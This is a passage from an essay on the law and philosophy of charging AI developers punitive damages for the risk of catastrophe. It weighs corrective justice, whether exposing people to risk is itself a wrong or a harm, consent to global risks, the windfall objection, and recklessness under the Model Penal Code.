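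Both accounts could justify a punitive award to the trial participants if the developer had recklessly disregarded their safety, but neither justifies Weil's sum. Suppose two developers show the same reckless disregard for their participants, who suffer the same injuries, but one system has a 0.02 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and the other a 2 percent chance. Nezar would have little reason to award one group much more than the other, since both suffer about the same moral harm. Weil would charge the first developer $200 million and the second $20 billion. Weil would also impose these charges on developers who were not reckless, although in Nezar's theory recklessness is what creates the moral harm.

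### When the harm is spread across everyone

Adler, in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Global Warming* (2007), considers a proposal to make greenhouse gas emitters pay for environmental damage, and finds difficulties with each part of corrective justice theory as applied to climate change. A damaged coral reef usually belongs to no private person. It is hard to trace a particular loss of life or property to particular emissions. An individual's emissions may not be wrongful if they are too small to affect the temperature.

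Adler's solution is for governments to sue other governments. Australia could treat its reefs as public property and seek compensation from the United States, whose total emissions are large enough to matter. But he limits this to past damage. Australia would have a much weaker claim to money for preventing future damage, because someone who is merely likely to trespass on your property has not yet wronged you.

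In some respects, an AI catastrophe would fit the theory more easily than climate change does. A single developer's system might cause it alone, and the victims would lose their lives or property, which tort law plainly protects. Adler's solution still would not justify the risk charge, because a government suing on behalf of its whole population could not point to any damage either if the catastrophe never happened.

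Waiting for the damage would not help either, because nobody could collect the compensation owed after an uninsurable catastrophe. Corrective justice therefore provides no usable claim for such a risk, before or after the harm. If corrective justice is the only purpose of private law, protection against the largest dangers has to come from outside it.

The objection is compatible with the state providing that protection. William Andrews, who dissented in *Palsgraf*, thought that everyone owes society as a whole a duty to avoid unnecessary danger, and described reckless driving as a wrong to the public at large. Prosecutors and regulators can enforce such a duty without finding an injured person to repay. A speeding fine does not compensate a pedestrian the driver might have hit, and corrective-justice theorists need not object to it. The same is true of the civil penalties that California's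 Attorney General wants from OpenAI. In the clinical trial case, a court could award the participants their $10 million while a regulator separately fined the developer for endangering the public. Retributivists would have to judge whether the developer deserved a $2 billion fine.

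## Whether exposing people to risk wrongs them when no harm follows

The corrective-justice objection is much weaker if a developer wrongs people simply by endangering them. Philosophers often test this idea with Russian roulette. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who enters her housemate's room, points a revolver at the sleeping housemate and pulls the trigger. One of the six chambers holds a bullet, but the gun does not fire, and the shooter never plays again. Suppose also that the housemate never learns what happened.

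This is a pure risk imposition, which means exposing someone to a chance of harm that does not come about. The housemate never finds out, and her life goes on as it would have anyway. If she had found out, she might have lost sleep or moved house, but learning of the risk would have caused that, not the risk itself. Almost everyone still thinks the shooter did something terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether the shooter wronged the housemate and, if so, whether she also harmed her.

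Harming someone is usually defined as leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, while wronging her means treating her in a way she has a right not to be treated. A person who injures an attacker in self-defence harms him without wronging him. Courts normally award damages only for harm, so if risk is itself a harm, a developer that endangered everyone might owe damages even though nothing happened. If exposing people to risk only wrongs them, a fine or an injunction looks easier to justify than damages.

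### Risk as a harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that risk is itself a harm. As other philosophers report her reasoning, people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and lowers their welfare. The roulette case seems to fit, since the housemate would have objected to the risk.

Bowen replies that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries. A man who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home. Likewise, frustrating the housemate's wish not to be at risk does her no harm if she escapes unhurt. Some people may hate risk for its own sake, but the shooter's conduct would be just as serious if the housemate were not one of them. Zhou defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges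 that it is widely unpopular.

Bowen also objects to any view on which risk is a harm. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm. One person faces a 50 percent chance of the shock, another faces a 25 percent chance, and both receive it. If the risks were harms too, worth 50 and 25 units, the first person would have suffered 150 units and the second 125. Yet most people would say that the two suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. But then receiving the shock, rather than escaping it, added only 50 units of harm for the first person and 75 for the second, although the shock was the same. Bowen sees no good explanation for this difference, and it is hard to think of one.

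Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks how a probability could damage anyone's interests. In one of his cases, a shooter has loaded a blank by mistake. She believes there is a one in six chance of killing her victim, but that chance exists only in her mind, and her belief does nothing to him. In another case, the risk doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A lottery machine with 20 balls will fire a gun at a man on a park bench if it draws number 13. Suppose a guardian of the man's interests learns from a perfect predictor of the draw that number 13 will not come up. The guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine, so Rowe concludes that the risk was not harming the man.

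In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson answers that there was no risk if anyone could predict the draw with certainty. He defines an objective risk as the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have after learning all the relevant facts. Facts about the world determine this number, as they determine the temperature. An objective risk can set back someone's interest in safety without her knowing, just as extreme heat can make running unsafe.

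That is a good answer to Rowe, but it gives an odd result for the first nuclear test. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) recounts that before the Trinity detonation in July 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists who studied the question thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so an ideal reasoner would have put the chance at zero. By Stefánsson's definition, the test therefore exposed nobody to that risk.

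Yet if the test wronged the rest of humanity, it was because the people in charge went ahead without knowing it was safe. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and said more research was needed.

Weil's risk charge depends on what a developer should have foreseen, so it could apply to a system that was never capable of a catastrophe. Such a system posed no objective risk of one, so treating objective risk as a harm would not justify the charge. Justifying it requires a wrong that depends on the evidence available at the time.

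Another common measure of risk is frequency. On this measure, someone has a 10 percent risk of a heart attack if 10 percent of relevantly similar people have one. The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2003) concluded in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing risk in this sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if both require harm. Frequencies are little help with AI, because we can't observe similar worlds that built it and count how many survived.

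### Lost options and lost respect

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, accepts that a pure risk does no material harm but thinks it can set back a person's autonomy. A person needs a range of worthwhile options to run her own life, and risks can make some of them unsafe. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes that route away from walkers, even if none of them steps on the trap.

This explains the trap well, but Bowen doubts that it explains the roulette. The housemate was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. The shooter may have taken away her option of sleeping safely, but that hardly seems the main thing wrong with pointing a gun at her. Babies raise a similar difficulty, since they have no autonomy to lose, yet playing roulette with a baby is no better. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, gives the example of someone who shoots at a patient in a coma and misses. Oberdiek's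 account also fits a risk of extinction awkwardly, because walkers who learn of the trap can take another path, while a danger to everyone everywhere makes all options less safe.

Placani suggests that the gunman treats the patient as a target and so sets back the patient's interest in dignity, that is, in having others respect their equal moral worth. She counts this as a harm. Rowe points out that a shooter who unknowingly loads a blank shows the same contempt, despite having no objective chance of killing anyone. If so, the insult comes from the act rather than the danger. This is a reason to deny that the risk is a harm, but it doesn't affect Placani's other claim, that the shooter wrongs the victim.

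Placani's argument is harder to apply to AI developers, who do not want a catastrophe. She defends it only for people who increase a risk because they mean to do harm. She thinks reckless or negligent risks can offend dignity too, but does not say which ones. A developer is more like the drunk driver in Rowe's opening example, who swerves past a pedestrian without hitting him or being noticed. Rowe thinks it plausible that the driver wrongs the pedestrian, perhaps because she could not justify her driving to him.

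Some philosophers doubt even that. Stephen Perry (not the Perry of Adar and Perry) denies that a risk of harm can be a harm but allows that it might be a wrong. Heidi Hurd goes further and argues that taking a risk means risking doing wrong, so it would be circular to call the risk itself the wrong. On her view only the result counts, so the housemate has no complaint. This view is simple, and it fits the fact that the housemate's life went on as before. But if the housemate learned the truth ten years later, she would surely have a complaint against the shooter that a stranger across town would not. Placani also answers the charge of circularity convincingly by arguing that firing at someone is one wrong and killing her would be another.

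Bowen thinks the shooter violated the housemate's right to be safe. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Timothy Williamson between a ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but the second easily could have. Bowen suggests that people have rights against injury and also against others making it easy for injury to happen. This idea seems promising for near misses, which may show how easily things could have gone worse. It does not cover the Trinity test, because the atmosphere could not easily have ignited. Bowen also mentions a simpler view that fits that case better, which is that it is wrong to act when the evidence suggests that the act may kill people and there is no adequate reason to take the chance.

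### The paralysis problem

If every imposed risk wrongs someone, almost everything is forbidden, because even driving to the shops endangers pedestrians. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. A moral theory also can't simply forbid harm and permit risk because, as the legal scholar Barbara Fried wrote, "no conduct, judged ex ante, is certain to harm others". Judged beforehand, even firing a gun at someone's head is not certain to harm them, since the gun may jam. A workable theory therefore has to allow some risks, such as driving to the shops, while forbidding others, such as playing Russian roulette with someone else's life.

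George Fletcher, a criminal and tort law theorist, proposed in 1972 that liability should depend on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, so ordinary driving gives none of them a special claim. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing comparable to the pilot, so they should be able to recover damages if the plane crashes into them.

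Like Fletcher's pilot, a frontier AI developer imposes a risk on people who mostly impose no such risk in return, although rival developers may endanger one another. The developer's staff would also die in the catastrophe, as the pilot would in a crash. This may show that they are sincere, but it does not make the risk reciprocal. Fletcher, however, was deciding who should pay for injuries, and his principle gives the householders nothing unless the plane crashes. The principle helps identify which risks need a justification, but charging developers for those risks in advance requires a further argument.

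Johann Frick's solution is to ask whether an act can be justified to each person given that person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out and criticizes this solution. It is a form of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if no individual could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaints rather than adding up many small ones.

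In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full protection and a 0.1 percent chance of none, so about 1,000 are likely to die. Rüger puts death at 0, full health at 10 and, for the sake of argument, life with a paralysed leg at 8. The risky vaccine then gives each child an average of 9.99, and anyone caring for a single child would choose it. Frick concludes that we may choose it for all of them, because we can tell each child that we did what was best for that child given what we knew. Driving can pass the same test if the benefits of the roads outweigh the danger for each person.

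Rüger objects with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot the one in ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the 25 in thicker glass, who will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their well-being to 9.5. If we can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism tells us to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in it. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots the single hostage and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's theory favours letting her die. It seems wrong that her life should depend on whether we can see through the glass. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker knows. Since one hostage is already in the fatal box, she would presumably keep her full complaint. But this approach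 would again leave no one with a complaint about the Trinity test.

Frick's approach also has an unwelcome implication for AI. Suppose that a new system has a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone, that it gives one dying patient an extra 1 percent chance of survival, and that it benefits nobody else. The patient gains about five times as much as any healthy person stands to lose. Contractualists do not add up complaints, so it makes no difference that eight billion people share the danger, and the theory appears to favour deployment. They could avoid this result by giving a person's complaint about being endangered more weight than a patient's claim to be helped, which in this example would mean more than about five times as much.

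Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from a right not to be put at risk, but he allows others to expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers accept danger from other drivers in return for using the roads themselves. The risks exchanged don't have to be of the same kind, so someone who lives near a chemical plant may benefit in return from a railway that endangers people elsewhere.

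Hansson's condition is the most useful of the three tests for AI because it takes account of shared benefits without treating a benefit to one person as enough to justify the risk. New medicines might help people who never use an AI system or own shares in an AI company. But a farmer without an internet connection faces the same chance of extinction as a major shareholder, and will probably gain far less. The condition would require developers or governments to show that the arrangement is fair to the farmer as well as beneficial overall. It would not require her permission, though some people will think it should.

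### Consent to a global risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. A sane passenger would say no. Häggström compared this with OpenAI's upcoming decision, in August 2025, to release GPT-5. The model's benefits were much greater than five saved minutes, but the possible loss was also much greater than four deaths, and nobody had a reliable estimate of its probability. Unlike OpenAI, the taxi driver also asked permission. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without causing a catastrophe, so if the release did carry such a risk, it was a pure risk imposition on everyone alive.

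Asking everyone for consent is impossible, and giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. Häggström discusses this problem using Hansson's work on informed consent, the rule that doctors need a patient's agreement before treatment. Hansson thinks the term is misleading for a procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He argues that the companies treat the public unjustly by going ahead without this consent.

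Collective consent is a reasonable standard for a new airport or a power station. It is less satisfactory for a global danger, because American voters cannot consent for people in Kenya or Japan. A worldwide vote would make the decision more legitimate and might help to satisfy Hansson's demand for a fair system, but the losing side would still bear a risk they had not consented to.

Any consent would also have to cover more than one release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the total risk would exceed 50 percent after 35 releases, far more than someone who accepted 2 percent once had agreed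 to.

### When nobody would be left to complain

It is usually reasonable to overlook a near miss. When a car narrowly misses a pedestrian, she may let the matter drop, knowing that she or her family could have sued if it had hit her. Extinction would leave nobody alive to sue, so under a rule that lets people complain only after they have been injured, nobody could ever complain about it.

Extinction would leave no one to complain. That is a good reason not to make people wait for harm before complaining about the risk of it, but it does not prove that risking extinction wrongs anyone. A murder victim cannot complain afterwards either, and the murderer has still wronged him. His relatives and the state can act on his behalf, whereas extinction would remove them too. The lack of anyone to complain therefore affects when people can enforce a claim, but does not settle whether they have one.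 People have to complain about extinction itself beforehand. If they survive, they can later complain that someone put them at risk, but only if the exposure was itself a wrong or a harm.

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10 million billion future humans could live on Earth. It is doubtful whether people who never exist could have a complaint, and according to the person-affecting views that Rowe mentions, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Häggström considers the argument about future generations unnecessary, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. The complaint of people now alive seems strong enough without that argument.

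People who want to complain about a risk before it causes harm would most obviously turn to their government. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life in international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action when delay could cause irreversible harm. If they are right, a citizen could demand regulation without first showing that a disaster was likely. But this duty falls on states, so it does not follow that a developer owes the citizen money.

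In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend a theory that might show that such a debt is owed. The theory comes from the philosopher David McCarthy and, like Schroeder's proposal, makes people liable for the risks they impose. But a developer that risks a global catastrophe would then be liable to everyone. The roulette player aimed at one person, whereas a developer that risks extinction endangers the farmer as much as the injured participants in Weil's clinical trial. The participants can claim compensation for their injuries, which she cannot, but their claim to the risk charge is no stronger than hers.

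## The objection that one plaintiff collects for a risk everyone bore

In Weil's clinical trial example, each participant loses $100,000 and gets that sum back, plus $20 million for a risk of catastrophe that everyone alive bore. Critics of punitive damages call such money a windfall. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003) quotes Chief Justice Ryan of Wisconsin, who in 1877 could not see why a victim who had already been fully compensated "should receive anything more". He also could not see why the public did not get the money if the court was punishing someone on the public's behalf.

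This objection contains two complaints. The public can complain that the participants have no better claim to the $2 billion than anybody else. The developer can complain that a lawsuit by 100 people it injured in a drug trial is being used to punish it for a different wrong, endangering the whole world. If the court burned the $2 billion, nobody would receive a windfall, but the developer would still have its complaint.

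The usual reasons for punitive damages are retribution and deterrence. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* points out that both concern only the wrongdoer, so they can explain why a defendant should pay but not why the plaintiff should receive the money.

### Punishing only the wrong done to the plaintiff

The legal scholar Thomas Colby develops the developer's complaint most fully in *Beyond the Multiple Punishment Problem* (2003), which starts from a lawsuit over a car. A Dr. Gore bought a new BMW without knowing that the company had repainted it. The repainting reduced the car's value by $4,000. The jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had sold about 1,000 repainted cars. If all 1,000 buyers had sued and won the same award, BMW would have paid $4 billion for $4 million of harm.

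Most critics worried about this repetition, but Colby thinks even the first award was unfair. A manufacturer might win 950 of 1,000 suits over the same product, lose one to a sympathetic plaintiff, and then have to pay punitive damages for all 1,000 customers, including those who had already lost. In a trial about one customer, the manufacturer would have no real chance to show that other customers were never harmed or had waited too long to sue.

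Colby argues that courts originally used punitive damages to punish only the insult to the plaintiff. In the 1760s, several Englishmen sued the king's messengers for raiding their homes in search of the people behind a seditious pamphlet. One jury awarded £1,000, another £300, and others £200, and each considered only the raid on that plaintiff's home. The man who received £300 was a journeyman printer whom the messengers had held for six hours. *Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green, 2023), a paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, puts his award at almost 300 times his weekly wage. So Colby's theory allows awards far above the plaintiff's financial loss. If the developer had recklessly allowed its system to coerce people into the trial, those people might deserve much more than $100,000 each. But the amount would depend on how the developer had treated them, not on the risk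 of a global catastrophe.

According to Justia, the US Supreme Court held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A jury may treat danger to the public as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was, but it may count only potential harm to the plaintiff when it compares the award with the harm that might have happened.

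Counting only the potential harm to the plaintiffs would nearly eliminate the risk charge. Divided among everyone at risk, the $2 billion is 25 cents a person, or $25 for the 100 participants. Even a 0.2 percent chance of human extinction, with each life valued at $10 million, comes to only $20,000 per participant, a thousandth of what Weil would award.

Colby's worry about lost defences is less serious for a risk charge than it was for BMW. BMW might have disputed the account of each of the other 999 buyers. A catastrophe that never happened has no individual victims, so the developer can dispute both relevant questions, how likely the catastrophe was and how bad it would have been, in a single trial. Weil also avoids repeated awards by dividing the charge among the participants. If they sued separately and each jury awarded the full $2 billion, the developer would owe $200 billion. *Surprisingly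 Punitive Damages* suggests another solution for damages that a defendant should pay only once: letting the awards run concurrently, as prison sentences can.

The BMW buyers, though, had been cheated and could have sued. Colby notes that a plaintiff can get punitive damages only after proving an ordinary legal claim, and under existing tort law nobody has such a claim for the catastrophe. If the law did recognize that exposing people to risk wrongs them, the participants would be collecting on eight billion other people's claims, and Colby thinks it makes no sense for a stranger to enforce someone's right to see a private wrong punished. Lens, in *Pushing for the Injury*, similarly argues that punitive damages should rest only on the injury for which the defendant is liable.

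As a moral argument, Colby's history is not very persuasive. The practice of English juries in the 1760s is no guide to what a legislature should do about AI. Colby also mentions that for centuries victims, rather than the Crown, brought many of England's criminal prosecutions, so a private person can coherently ask a court to punish a public wrong. Colby's argument about procedure is better. Someone accused of a wrong against society normally gets the protections of criminal law, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant facing punitive damages does not. This seems to me the part of the developer's complaint that any version of the charge has to address.

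### Sharing the award with the state

Several American states already take a share of punitive awards. Sharkey counted eight in 2003. Alaska, Missouri and Utah took 50 percent, Oregon 60 percent, and Georgia, Indiana and Iowa 75 percent, while Illinois let the trial judge decide. Most of these states let the plaintiff's lawyers take their full fee from the whole award before the split, but Indiana and Oregon made the plaintiff pay the lawyers from the plaintiff's share.

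Suppose a legislature gave the trial participants 25 percent of the $2 billion. Each would receive $5 million before legal fees, which is still 50 times the injury. If the lawyers charge a third, the money goes as follows:

| Recipient | Lawyers paid from the participants' quarter | Lawyers paid before the split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 participants | $333 million | $333 million |
| Lawyers | $167 million | $667 million |
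| State | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

Each participant keeps about $3.3 million under either fee rule. The choice of rule determines whether $500 million goes to the lawyers or the state, so a legislature that cares about windfalls should consider what the lawyers receive as well as what their clients do.

The split mostly answers the public's complaint but does nothing for the developer, which pays the same $2 billion in the same lawsuit. Sharkey suggests it may even make matters worse, because the state is in effect "bribed" to overlook the missing procedural protections.

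Giving the participants only 25 percent of the charge would probably not weaken the incentive to sue by much. They would sue over their injuries anyway, so their share only has to make it worth proving the larger danger too. If proving it costs $30 million in expert evidence and legal work, and succeeds one time in three, the participants and their lawyers would need to expect more than $90 million from a win, or 4.5 percent of a $2 billion charge. These figures are invented, but they show why a fixed percentage is a crude tool. If the charge were $20 billion, a quarter would be $5 billion, although the evidence might cost no more to gather.

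Settlements are a bigger problem. A verdict would cost the developer $2 billion and give the participants' side $500 million, so both would do better by settling privately for any amount in between. If they settle for $1 billion, the state gets nothing and the developer pays half of what deterrence requires. A legislature could apply the split to settlements too, but the parties would then have a reason to describe most of the money as compensation for injuries.

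### Societal damages and decoupling

Sharkey wants courts to stop treating all of this money as punishment. She proposes "societal damages", which would compensate people the defendant harmed who are not in court. In the BMW case, part of the award could have gone to the other buyers. Where the victims are hard to identify, the money could go to a fund that helps people with similar losses.

For ordinary mass harms, this is a good answer to the public's complaint. It partly answers the defendant too, since compensating victims is not punishment. Plaintiffs would still need some reward for proving other people's losses. But Sharkey's proposal depends on real losses, so the label would fit the $2 billion only if exposure to the risk were itself a harm.

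The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che made a proposal that does not depend on any such loss. As Sharkey explains, they suggested "decoupling" what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives. Raising the defendant's payment above an ordinary award makes potential defendants more careful. The plaintiff's award can then be lowered, which discourages some suits and so reduces care, until care returns to its original level. Society gets the same amount of care with fewer lawsuits to pay for.

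Decoupling answers the public's complaint by treating the plaintiff's award as an incentive, which need only be large enough to get plaintiffs to sue. The developer's complaint remains, and may grow, because the developer pays more. The savings in legal costs also matter less here, since $30 million is minor beside a $2 billion charge. A drop in the number of suits would be more serious. Suppose near misses are so rare that the charge is already $20 billion. If smaller awards led plaintiffs to sue after only one near miss in three, the charge would have to triple to $60 billion, which is more than the developer's $50 billion in assets.

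There is, however, a good reason to limit the plaintiff's award. Sharkey notes that windfalls can discourage potential victims from protecting themselves. Many people would gladly suffer a $100,000 injury for $20 million, and some might volunteer for a suspicious drug trial in the hope of such an award.

### A safety fund

The money could also go to a fund for a particular purpose. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court did this although no statute required it. An insurer had refused in bad faith to cover a woman's cancer treatment, and after her death her husband won $2.5 million in compensation and $49 million in punitive damages. The court cut the punitive award to $30 million and offered him $10 million of it. The rest, after legal fees, was to support cancer research at Ohio State University.

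The AI safety fund Weil suggests would have the same effect on the incentive to sue as giving the money to the state, because plaintiffs would lose the same amount either way. But it answers the public's complaint better. The people who bore the risk live all over the world, and sending each of them 25 cents would cost more than the payments were worth. Published safety research could benefit all of them, whereas money in a state's general budget would mostly benefit that state's taxpayers. A victims' fund makes less sense for the risk charge, since the catastrophe has no victims, though it could help people injured in other AI accidents when the developers responsible could not pay.

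None of this changes the developer's position. A developer that objects to paying for risks that strangers bore in a private lawsuit will still object if the money goes to research.

### The reward as a bounty

Defenders of large awards can reply that plaintiffs and their lawyers earn the money by exposing a public danger. The Ohio court said that its division of the award had to recognize the husband's effort in bringing the case. In 1987 the American Bar Association proposed giving the plaintiff and lawyer a reasonable part of each punitive award for their work, with the rest going to public purposes.

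The federal False Claims Act is a closer comparison. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it, and keep part of the money recovered. Few people think the whistleblower must have lost as much as the government did to deserve a share. The reward is fair because the information is valuable and informants may risk their careers to provide it. Similarly, a lawsuit over the drug trial could force the developer to hand over records showing that it had ignored warnings about its system. A reward might also persuade a reluctant victim, such as Hugging Face, to go to court.

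This argument supports paying the participants something, but not $20 million each. A bounty should reflect the effort, the personal risk and the value of the information. Most participants may have contributed little beyond being injured, and one well-prepared case could expose the danger as effectively as 100. An employee who reported the same fault before the trial began would have done more for the public, but would receive nothing under Weil's scheme, which pays only people injured in a near miss.

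The comparison is more useful for answering the developer. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act enforces the government's claim, with the government's permission. A legislature could make the charge for risk a debt to the public, and let an injured participant or an employee sue for it on the state's behalf in return for a capped reward. It could also require stronger proof than an ordinary civil case does. The developer would then answer to the public for endangering it, and the remaining $1.5 billion or more could go to safety research.

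The windfall objection would have little force against a charge of that kind, even if it were still $2 billion. It is much stronger against judges who add the charge to a private lawsuit on their own authority, as Weil believes state courts could. Sending most of the money to a fund would not solve the problem, because nobody would have authorized the participants to collect it.

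## What a developer deserves for a small chance of a very large harm

Suppose a legislature authorizes the risk charge, caps what plaintiffs can collect and sends the rest to safety research. A retributivist will still ask whether the developer deserves to pay $2 billion. Weil would impose the charge without proof of malice or recklessness, so it could punish developers who had been careful. Even a reckless developer may deserve to pay less than the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked, so a legislature that required proof of recklessness could still set the charge too high.

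### What recklessness requires

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four culpable states of mind. A person causes harm purposely if he is trying to, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to result. He is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the act and what the person knew.

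A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. To be reckless in releasing one, a developer must have been aware of a substantial risk and have lacked an adequate reason for taking it. (Whether a company can be aware of anything, as opposed to the people who work there, is a separate problem.)

In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote many of developers' statements about catastrophe. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In an amended registration statement for its public share offering, filed in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry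 might be able to cover.

Such statements make it hard for a developer to claim that it never considered the possibility of catastrophe, but they don't show that it knew a particular release was dangerous. Amodei's 25 percent is an estimate for AI as a whole, including whatever other companies and governments do with it. Anthropic's warning to investors concerns the size of the harm rather than its probability, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose even remote dangers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In the same remarks, he called the risk from current models low. He was worried about much more capable systems that AI might help to build. Someone who holds both views could release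 today's model without believing that the release itself was a serious risk.

Internal evidence, such as a failed safety test or an employee's warning about the model in question, would be better proof that a developer knew of the danger than its public statements. If courts treated public statements as proof, they would penalize the developers who spoke most openly about the danger, and the others would learn to say less.

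Tests raise a similar problem. A developer that tests its model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway is reckless, while one that skips the test because it might not like the result may be unaware of the danger, and so only negligent. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons asks in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003) whether recklessness is always worse than negligence, and whether the Code needs a further category such as culpable indifference. The developer that avoided the test seems at least as blameworthy as the one that ran it. The public statements are more useful here, because if a company's chief executive thinks AI has a 25 percent chance of going very badly, the company has strong reason to test its own models, and its failure to do so is hard to explain as innocent.

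### Is a 0.2 percent risk substantial?

An airline that knowingly sent up a plane with a one in 500 chance of crashing would be reckless by almost anyone's standard, even though that chance may sound too small to count as substantial. The Code tells juries to consider the "nature and degree" of the risk, which suggests that they should look at how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

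Simons also asks whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate requirements. If they are, taking a risk is not reckless when the harm is unlikely enough, however poor the reason for taking it. If they depend on each other, a small chance of harm may be enough when the person has no good reason to take it. The second reading seems better for catastrophic risks. Someone who took a one in 500 chance of killing 100,000 people as a joke should not escape punishment just because the deaths were unlikely.

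### Benefits and rivals

Taking a large risk is not reckless if there is a good enough reason for it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, reasonably believing the patient has no safer chance of survival. The drafters admitted they could not reduce this judgment to a formula. The jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

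An AI developer can point to large benefits too, including new medicines that might save many lives. But the surgeon's patient stands to gain from the operation and has usually agreed to its risk, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe also falls on people who never use the system. The surgeon also has no safer option, while a developer can often wait, test the system further or release it to fewer people. A model's benefits therefore justify only the risk that the developer could not reasonably have avoided. In the earlier example, a $500 million precaution would halve the risk. Even if the model is worth releasing, its benefits do not excuse skipping the precaution, because the public would have received nearly all of them with the precaution in place.

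Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. If a medical system would save 1,000 people a month, a developer that spends a year looking for a very slight improvement in safety may be making a mistake. Saving those lives could justify an early release, but only if the developer weighed them against the risk. A developer that released early to beat a competitor's announcement cannot justify its decision afterwards by citing the lives saved.

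Many developers also believe that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. City AM reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going despite believing their technology could cause human extinction. This pressure explains their decision but doesn't justify it, just as a hired killer is no less guilty because someone else was ready to take the job.

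The argument is stronger when the release makes the world safer. Suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a developer's system carries a 0.2 percent chance and customers adopt it instead, the developer has halved the risk. But if the rival releases its system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total rises to about 0.6 percent. The defence therefore depends on whether the release replaces the more dangerous system. A developer that relies on it should be able to show why it expected the rival to hold back, and a general belief that someone else would have released a dangerous system is not enough.

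### Punishing developers who were not reckless

Weil drops the requirement of malice or recklessness, arguing that plaintiffs could seldom prove either. This overstates the difficulty a little. Recklessness does not require wanting the harm; drunk drivers, for example, rarely want to hit anyone. The hard part is proving what people inside the company knew, and access to its records would help.

A developer can take every available precaution and still be reckless. If nobody knows how to make a system safe enough, the careful choice may be not to release it. A developer that understands this and releases it anyway without adequate reason meets the Code's definition of recklessness, however much it spent on safety. So dropping the recklessness requirement matters only for developers that were unaware of the danger, had a good reason to accept it, or cannot be shown to have been reckless.

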